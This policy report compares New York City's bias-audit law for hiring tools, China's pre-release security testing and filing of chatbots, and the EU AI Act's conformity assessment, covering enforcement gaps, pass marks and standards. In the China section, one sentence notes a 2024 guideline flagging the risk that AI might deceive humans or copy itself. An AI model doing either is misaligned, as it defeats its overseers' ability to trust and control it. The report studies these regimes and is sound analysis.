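The first large attempt to check compliance with the law came a few months after enforcement began. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. The employers were a random sample, drawn mainly from firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates and from leading internship providers. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not have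 seen a notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

The study does not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, has never heard of the law, or is still looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit but be withholding the results, or have posted them somewhere a student could not find in half an hour. Some of these are violations and others are legal, but the public cannot tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

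The 18 reports are also not a count of employers that the law applies to, since one employer published its audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. When the researchers wrote to employers to check their findings, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said that it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York. Some applicants might consider that a success for the law, but it would not be visible on any website.

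Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audit reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because some tracking software would not meet the city's definition and some of these companies may not hire in New York. It is not known how many Fortune 500 companies the law covers.

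### Which results reach the public

The published audits may also overrepresent tools with good results. After removing duplicates, Wright and colleagues had 13 reports, in which nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet according to *Auditing Work*, a companion study, auditors said that many and perhaps most of the tools on the market fall below this four-fifths threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and may have removed the report simply because it stopped using the tool in New York.

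Employers have a clear motive to withhold a bad audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives the EEOC and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost it much more. The researchers think their data fit the pattern that selective publication would produce, but they cannot prove it because they cannot see the unpublished audits.

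Gerchick and colleagues report a seemingly very different result, with 53% of their audits having at least one ratio below 0.8. Most of the difference may come from how the two teams counted. A full audit covers two sexes, seven race or ethnicity categories and up to 14 combinations, so it can contain more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. The other team's nine low ratios could likewise be spread across most of its 13 reports. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate below four-fifths of a White group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

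Employers do publish some unfavourable audit results, but these don't show how many worse ones employers have not published.

An employer or its auditor can also make the results look better by choosing which past data to use. The city sets few rules on this choice, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The published summary must explain the data's source, and DCWP wants it to explain any limit on region or period, but readers cannot check the explanation against the full records.

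### Test data and borrowed data

An auditor is supposed to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. If there is too little for a statistically significant audit, the rule permits test data, meaning any other data. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant" or set requirements for test data, saying the field needs room to develop.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of audit reports used historical data and 16% used test data; they could not tell what the other 9% used. Some audits satisfied the form of the law but used data that gave no information about bias. At least one relied on scores for invented applicants that came from a random-number function. These scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so the impact ratios will tend towards 1 however the real tool behaves. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection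 rate.

Pooling historical data from several employers makes it hard to judge any one employer's use of a tool. Gerchick and colleagues found it was often impossible to tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted results for tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to come from the same analysis. The rule may well allow this, but employers set their own cut-off scores, and one that interviews only the top 5% of applicants could have a much wider gap between groups than the pooled figure shows.

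The reports also have smaller faults. More than half the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible because the ratio divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. In 86%, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 employers may have ignored the yearly deadline, or some may have stopped using the tool.

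One vendor announced that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

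The Comptroller's most telling finding came from repeating DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. Where DCWP had found one problem, the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. No tribunal has considered these potential violations, but a difference in judgment doesn't easily explain the gap. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it didn't use the workbook or consult the office for these companies.

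The 32 companies were also the easy cases, because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified them as having posted something. We can't infer anything from the 17 or the one about employers that posted nothing.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relies mostly on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if every call got through, applicants who receive no notice would have no reason to suspect that software rejected them, so they would be unlikely to complain about it.

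DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. The first point is weak because an agency that loses most complaints and does not look for violations would see little evidence either way. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, proper tracking of complaints, checks on whether employers renew their audits every year, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

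DCWP would not study why it receives so few complaints, set up a process to find violations that no one has complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department has the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely uses it. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave it no such power. Timko and Schmidt still expect stricter enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits, produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied, and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

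### What changed in 2026

The official pages show a new effort to strengthen enforcement in general, but no change to the rules for hiring tools. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's page on the law, still linked to the original law, the 2023 rule and the 2023 guidance. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect city employees and hiring for city jobs, but does not amend Local Law 144.

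The department itself has changed more. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. It also has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI stresses enforcing existing laws. The department has to divide its attention between hiring tools and other issues such as personalised prices, hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, but WilmerHale does advise companies to list the hiring tools they use.

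Such lists could largely resolve null compliance. In 2023 DCWP advised employers to record every electronic tool they used in hiring and how they used it. If investigators asked a sample of large employers for those records, they could find out which of the employers that have posted no audit the law covers. The department rejected that kind of search in its reply to the Comptroller, before its budget changed.

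## China: security tests before a chatbot is released

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must test it for safety, send the results to the government and let officials try the model. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market until its officials are satisfied with the chatbot's answers. New York's regulator, by contrast, mostly waits for complaints about hiring tools already in use.

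Seven Chinese government bodies issued rules for generative AI in July 2023, effective that August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an unofficial English text of the rules, covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public. Companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The legal basis for these assessments is thin, because the measures do not define that phrase.

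Article 17 also does not say that the filing must come before release. It uses the filing system from an older rule on recommendation algorithms, which lets companies file up to ten working days after launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that the stricter procedure developed in practice. Officials kept the old filing, which is largely a formality, and added a second one for public generative AI in which they test the model themselves. The lawyers said that the procedure kept changing and that companies could have quite different experiences of it.

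### From application to filing number

The Guangzhou city government's website carries a guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, which sets out the steps.

1. **Application.** The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and gets a filing form.
2. **The company's own test.** The company assesses the model and writes a report. Under the 2024 technical document described below, it may hire an outside agency instead. If it does the work itself, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person who checked legal compliance must all sign the report, although one person can sign in two of these roles.
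3. **The dossier.** The company submits the report with its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra content filters switched on and some without them.
4. **Provincial review and retest.** Provincial officials read the documents and run their own safety test. If the model fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits it again.
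5. **National review.** The CAC in Beijing reviews the documents and the model again. A model that passes gets a filing number, and one that fails has to start the filing again.

The unfiltered accounts matter because blocking a keyword can hide a bad answer without changing the model's tendency to give it. By comparing filtered and unfiltered accounts, a tester can tell how much of a chatbot's good behaviour comes from the filters. Few outside assessors in the earlier cases had such access.

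It is less clear who runs the official tests. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced them to other agencies, but could not identify which. Scholars have disagreed about whether the whole procedure is a registration or a licence. For public chatbots, "licence" seems the better word, since officials can withhold the number indefinitely.

Some products, such as a homework helper that sends pupils' questions to a large chatbot, are built on another company's filed model. Their developers register with the local office of the CAC and do not have to submit an assessment report. Police officials say these developers must still assess their own services, so the exemption seems to cover only the submission. Apps that are already running must display the name and number of the model they use.

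### What the company has to test

A national committee on cybersecurity standards sets the detailed requirements. It released a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024, and a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides both in English, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). State institutes and universities helped draft the 2025 standard, as did Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose own models have to meet it.

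The 2025 standard sets these thresholds:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
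| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The percentages are the same as in 2024. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 listed risks, which range from inciting separatism to invading someone's privacy. The company must update each bank of questions at least once a month.

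A developer could pass the first refusal test by making its chatbot refuse anything that sounds political, but the chatbot would then fail the second. The second test's questions, which a chatbot must answer, cover China's system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each. A chatbot therefore has to discuss many sensitive subjects, and the other tests limit what it can say about them.

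The legal force of these numbers is a little uncertain. GB/T marks a recommended standard, not a compulsory one. The main text sets the 90% pass mark and the 5% limit on data sources, but the sample sizes and the other pass marks are in an appendix "for reference". According to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored the appendix would be taking a risk.

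Companies may face stricter requirements in practice. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. Those figures came from unnamed people familiar with the matter and are at least ten times the standard's minimums.

### Political content and the other risks

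The 31 risks fall into five groups. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk, which gives the following totals for the smallest permitted bank of 2,000 questions.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions | Share of the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 20% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 | 5% |
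| Violations of people's rights, including privacy and health | 7 | 140 | 7% |
| Wrong or useless answers in services such as medical advice | 2 | 40 | 2% |
| Left to the company | – | 870 | 43.5% |

Three risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national interest or image, and undermining national unity. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many countries also restrict. "False and harmful information" could mean a fake cancer cure or a true report that the government denies, depending on who decides.

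Under these minimums, discrimination gets slightly more questions than core values, but politics gets more weight elsewhere. The company's list of blocked keywords must have at least 200 entries for each risk in the core-values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. There is no minimum for commercial violations, privacy or the other rights of individuals. According to Axios, about half of the questions that companies submitted as ones to be refused concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

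The rules on training data give privacy more attention than the tests of answers do. A company must have people's consent, or another legal basis, before it trains on their personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information. The suggested check is to sample at least 4,000 items from all the training data, look for personal information and trace the consent for any they contain. The check is failed if even one item has personal information without consent or another legal basis.

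The standard barely covers the dangers that concern researchers of the most advanced AI. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive humans, copy itself, or be used to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these risks, and the 2025 standard leaves the passage out. A tester could count instructions for a nerve agent under terrorism or danger to health, but the standard sets no separate threshold for them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's AI safety institute did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently.

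### What a 90% pass mark means

A sample of 1,000 answers gives a fairly precise result. Suppose that a service would give acceptable answers to 88% of all the questions the company might have asked, just below the pass mark. In a random sample of *n* questions, with a true rate of *p*, the number of acceptable answers varies around *np* with a standard deviation of

√(*np*(1 − *p*)) = √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12) ≈ 10.3

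The service would therefore average 880 acceptable answers, and it needs 900 to pass. That is almost two standard deviations above its average, which happens about 3% of the time. The same calculation for other true rates shows how quickly the odds change:

| True rate | Average out of 1,000 | Chance of at least 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 880 | 3% |
| 89% | 890 | 17% |
| 90% | 900 | 53% |
| 91% | 910 | 88% |
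| 92% | 920 | 99% |

The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A service that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse, also two points below the required 95%, would pass about 10% of the time.

These odds are for a single attempt. The standard does not limit how many samples a company may draw or require it to report failed ones. If 88% of a service's answers are acceptable, a company that tested it on ten separate samples would have about a one in four chance of passing at least once, and could report only a passing result.

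A model can pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the test questions concern risky subjects and most users ask about other things. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so filters may stop some unacceptable answers from reaching users.

The larger weakness is that the pass mark applies to all the risks together. In the smallest bank, the group that includes privacy, reputation and health accounts for 7% of the questions if the company writes only the minimum. A model could answer all of them unacceptably, answer everything else well and still pass with about 93%. It could not pass if it did this with discrimination or core values, because each makes up at least a fifth of the bank.

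### When the company writes the questions

A random sample can only show how a model does on the question bank it is drawn from, and the company writes that bank. Suppose a model answers 80% of hard questions and 98% of easy ones acceptably. If half the bank is hard, its true rate of acceptable answers across the bank is 89%, and it will probably fail. If the company makes only 30% of the questions hard, the same model's rate rises to 92.6%, and it will almost certainly pass.

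The company can also train the model on its test questions. The 2025 standard recommends building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing again, but it doesn't require the company to keep separate questions for the final test. A model that has learned 2,000 safe answers may do much worse on a question the company didn't think of, or when a user leads up to a forbidden subject over several messages.

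The scoring has a similar problem. The standard expects companies to use classification models, programs that sort text into categories, both to clean training data and to judge answers. If the same program does both jobs and cannot recognise a certain kind of slur, it will leave the slur in the training data and miss it in the answers. The human-marked sample guards against this, as long as the markers are careful and have no reason to be lenient.

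The official retest is supposed to catch these problems. It probably catches some, since officials can ask whatever they want, but how many is unknown. Bit Wise found no official information on what the testers ask, though all the insiders interviewed agreed that content would be the main concern. Stu Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that specialised agencies now help AI companies pass the tests. It is unclear whether these agencies make models safer or just know what the testers ask.

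After release, the company again mostly assesses its own chatbot. The standard requires a new in-house assessment after each important update but does not define "important".

### Filings, refusals and delays

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications the lighter registration, according to the latest notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

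| Date | National filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies clearly use the procedure, whereas no one can show the same for New York's audits. But the pass rate can't be worked out from the number of filings, because the CAC publishes only the successful ones. A lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, because a company can adjust its model and try again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time, and others may give up.

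The Chinese technology news site 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of 305 Chinese models had filed, which is the closest available figure to a success rate. The other 55% had not necessarily been rejected, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have intended to release them.

There is little evidence on delays either. According to an unofficial compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, the full filing takes three to six months and the registration takes two to three. If that is roughly right, the wait is significant for developers, who may replace a model within a year. A lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume and was considering a full review only for the riskiest models. It now completes filings at a much higher rate, with 133 in September and October 2026 alone. Either it has more capacity or each review has become shorter,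 but it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

### Enforcement after release

Enforcement began with the app stores. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), by the lawyers 解 and 赵, reports that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

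In April 2026 the CAC started a national campaign against several abuses, including running a model without the required filing or registration. The first stage dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report from the state news agency. The campaign also covered weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-made content, and the report does not give a separate figure for unfiled services. Huawei's app store now checks for a filing when it reviews an app.

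Individual penalties look mild. 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes two cases from that year. A company in Jiangsu had not done a security assessment for its two websites, which passed users' questions to several large models. The local office gave it a warning and ordered it to correct the problem. A company in Sichuan had to take its chatbot and image generator offline because it had neither labelled the output nor met the assessment requirements. The reports mention a "content safety risk" in both cases but no harm to any user.

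During 2026, police from the Ministry of Public Security inspected models and services that had already filed or registered. They found that most operators still focused on making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable control over how outputs and data were used, according to *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a report in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The most common false signs of compliance were security equipment that companies had bought but did not use and rules that they had announced but did not follow. The ministry concluded that filing is an entry procedure and "not proof of safety".

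The report gives no number of inspections or failures, and the police may have their own reasons to find fault with a system that another agency runs. But the finding is plausible, because companies must pass a test that counts bad answers and appear to have prepared for it, while the standard's requirements on data protection and security depend mainly on documents and records. A company can produce those without changing what its staff do.

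### Who can rely on the result

The Chinese system has features that the Australian and American schemes lack. It checks a chatbot before release, as the EU's procedure does for high-risk systems. It sets numerical pass marks, and a government tester can use the model with and without its filters. A company whose model does badly has to change it, whereas an employer in New York can publish a poor audit and keep using the audited tool.

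The main objection is that the tests also serve censorship. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, given more than 100 prompts on around 30 topics, either refused to answer or gave replies in line with the government's official narrative. Asking in English, French or Japanese made almost no difference. This does not prove that the filing tests caused the censorship, because the 2023 measures make providers responsible for what their services generate, so companies would have reason to censor even without the tests. But the tests do make it harder to release an uncensored model, and better tests would make it even harder.

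A separate problem is that only the company and the state see the results, even for the parts of the test that have nothing to do with politics. A hospital in Shanghai that wants to know whether a chatbot treats women and men alike can find out that the service has a filing number, but not how it scored on gender discrimination, how many attempts it needed or who tested it. The CAC could publish each service's scores on discrimination and privacy without revealing the questions, and companies already need a procedure for recognising each of the 31 risks in an answer.

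## European Union: conformity assessment of high-risk AI

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) treats high-risk AI systems much as older EU laws treat lifts and medical devices. Before selling such a system, a company has to show that the system meets a list of legal requirements, sign a declaration and add the CE mark, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. A company will be able to put the mark on a hiring tool that nobody outside the company has examined, whereas in China officials test a chatbot before the public can use it.

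No company has had to do any of this yet. The duties for the first group of systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to December 2027. It moved the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028. There is therefore no record of compliance, only evidence about how ready the standards, assessors and authorities are.

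### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

The product route covers AI in goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices, for which the EU already has safety laws. The AI must be the product itself or one of its safety components, and the safety law must require an outside assessment of the product. In a lift, software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, while software that predicts the busiest floor probably isn't. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude systems that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

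The other route is a list of uses in eight areas, in Annex III of the Act:

- biometrics, such as recognising faces in a crowd
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The list includes systems that judge whether people are creditworthy, so it would cover the bank's loan-scoring model from the first section. It would also cover software that filters job applications.

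The developer, which the Act calls the provider, can decide that a system on the list is not high-risk if it only does minor work that poses no significant risk, such as sorting incoming documents by type. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, meaning they use personal data to assess things like people's reliability or performance at work.

As in New York, each company decides for itself whether the duty applies to it. But a European provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The amendments cut the amount of information providers must enter but kept the registration requirement. An authority that suspects abuse will therefore have a list of companies to start from, though the list will not include providers that ignore the Act altogether.

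The European Commission, the EU's executive, was supposed to publish guidelines with examples by February 2026. By June it had released a draft, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

### What the provider must have in place

The duties apply to anyone who puts a high-risk system on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

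| Duty | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against limits set in advance |
| Data governance | Use training and test data that are relevant, representative enough and as free of errors as possible, and look for bias in them |
| Technical documentation | Write a file from which an authority could judge whether the system complies |
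| Logging | Make the system record events automatically |
| Instructions for customers | Explain what the system is for, how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand its output, overrule it and stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level and keep to it |
| Quality management | Set written procedures for design, testing, data and changes, and make named staff responsible |
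| Monitoring after sale | Collect data on how the system performs in use, fix problems and report serious incidents |

The list is broader than any in the earlier cases but much vaguer than the Chinese standard, which sets a 90% pass mark. The Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, bias or any other property. Providers choose their own limits, which must suit the system's purpose, and an authority that disagrees with them has to argue about what "appropriate" means.

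Large companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### Checking oneself and being checked

The Act has two procedures of its own for showing that a system meets the requirements.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* quotes the three checks that the Act requires of a provider using internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the legal requirements, examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system does too, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. The procedure doesn't require a separate team, so the engineers who wrote the documentation can also approve it, whereas even the 2022 form in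 New South Wales divided responsibility among four officers.

The alternative involves a notified body, which is a testing or certification organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated as competent and independent and reported to the Commission. *Annex VII* of the Act, published by the European Commission, sets out the steps.

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and pays the fee.
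2. The notified body examines the quality management system.
3. It examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where it needs them. If the evidence does not convince it, it can ask for more tests or run its own.
4. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including the parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training.
5. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for systems on the Annex III list. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.
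6. The notified body keeps auditing the quality management system for as long as the certificate lasts, and must approve changes that could affect compliance.

An assessor with these powers can see far more than New York's bias auditors, who often struggled to obtain data. But the provider chooses and pays the assessor, which limits its independence. The exception is a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where a public authority takes the notified body's place, according to *Article 43 conformity assessment*.

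### Why a hiring tool needs no outside assessor

A provider can find the right procedure by answering these questions in order.

1. Is the system a product, or a safety component of one, that makes it high-risk under the product route? If so, the provider follows the procedure in that product's safety law, with the AI Act's requirements added.
2. If not, is its use on the Annex III list? If it isn't, the Act requires no conformity assessment.
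3. Does the system do only minor work, without profiling anyone? Then the provider can record its reasons, register the exemption and stop here.
4. Does the use fall in one of the seven areas other than biometrics? Then the provider uses internal control.
5. If it is a biometric system, has the provider fully applied official standards that cover the Act's requirements? Then it can choose either procedure. If it hasn't, or if the standards don't exist, it must go to a notified body.

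Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems' conformity, a procedure called internal control, as do providers of systems that score loans, mark exams or assess asylum claims. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers reasoned that professional certifiers had experience of product safety but that these systems posed different kinds of risk, so outside assessment should be limited "at least in an initial phase". The worry about certifiers' skills is reasonable, but it doesn't show that providers are any better at finding discrimination in their own products, and providers have less reason to look for it. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas, taking into account how well internal control works and whether there are enough assessors.

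The biometrics category covers identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits such as ethnicity, and recognising emotions. It does not cover unlocking a phone with one's own face. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, whether providers of biometric systems can choose their assessment procedure depends on standards. The standards for accuracy, data and the other technical requirements do not exist yet, so every biometric provider would need a notified body if the duties applied today.

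AI inside a regulated product usually gets a more independent check. Most software for reading X-rays, for example, already needs assessment by a notified body under medical device law, and the same body will check the AI requirements as part of that assessment. But some safety laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they fully follow official standards. The 2026 amendments make clear that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI, as long as they also apply standards covering all the AI Act's technical requirements.

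Separate laws cover cars and aircraft, and the EU will add similar AI requirements to those laws. The 2026 amendments moved machinery, including industrial robots, into this group. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law in time for them to apply by August 2028.

### One hiring tool, from design to CE mark

Suppose a company in Lyon is building a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for shop jobs. Evaluating job candidates is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The company can't claim the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, because the ranking is a form of profiling.

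The team first identifies the risks, which might include the tool ranking parents with career breaks or applicants with foreign qualifications too low. It then sets limits for the tests, for example that women's shortlisting rate must be at least 80% of men's. The company may borrow that figure from American practice or choose another, as long as it can defend the choice.

The training data consist of past hiring decisions by the company's customers. If the shops rarely hired applicants from ethnic minorities, the tool may learn to do the same. Testing for this may require data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The amended Act lets the company use such data if synthetic or anonymised data won't do, provided that it strictly controls access, shares the data with no one else and deletes them once it has corrected the bias. New York's auditors have to leave out applicants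 whose race is unknown. The company in Lyon may be allowed to collect this information, but it still has to persuade applicants to give it. The ban on sharing could also make it harder for an outsider to repeat the test.

The engineers then add a log of every ranking and a way for recruiters to see what affected an applicant's position and change that position. The company writes the instructions, which must state how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. All of this goes into the technical file. A small company can use a shorter official form, which the Commission must provide.

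The company then carries out internal control, perhaps using the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Most of the work should be finished by this stage. According to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a guide on a compliance website, the assessment is when the company finds out whether it did that work.

If the company concludes that the tool complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for that claim, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It registers itself and the tool in the EU database, where the public can read the declaration and the instructions. It then adds the CE mark, in digital form because the tool has no physical casing, and can start selling the tool.

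After the sale, the company has to collect data from its customers on how the tool performs. It must also report serious incidents, which can include breaches of discrimination law caused by the tool. If it changes the tool substantially, it has to repeat the assessment. Changes it planned and described in the original file don't count as substantial, which helps companies whose tools keep learning.

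A shop that uses the tool must tell applicants so and assign competent people to oversee it, but most of the duties stay with the vendor in Lyon. New York puts the duties on employers and none on vendors. The European arrangement makes more sense for tools that hundreds of employers rent, since the vendor has the model and the test results. However, as with New York's pooled audits, the vendor's tests may not reflect each employer's own cut-off score.

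A rejected job applicant will be able to look up the hiring tool and read its stated accuracy, but not the bias tests behind that figure. Nobody independent will have checked those tests unless an authority decides to. National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, can demand the tool's technical file and, under certain conditions, its source code. If a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI might with a hiring tool, supervision mostly falls to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which can also inspect premises.

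### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

EU product laws usually state a goal and leave the details to technical standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations (CEN and CENELEC for AI) to write these standards, and committees of experts draft them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, submits the reference for publication in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A standard that has gone through this process is called a harmonised standard.

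Providers don't have to use harmonised standards, but a system that conforms to one benefits from a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't. A provider that uses its own method may be just as compliant, but it has to explain why to every authority that asks. For a biometric system, whether the provider can avoid an outside assessor also depends on its use of the standards.

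This gives the drafting committees a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. If a bias standard requires tests for sex and ethnicity separately but not in combination, most providers will probably test them only separately. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to be more open about the drafting (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

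### EN 18286, the first standard for the Act

The first standard written for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026. The Commission published its reference in the Official Journal in October, through a decision that applies from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard therefore gives a presumption of conformity, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

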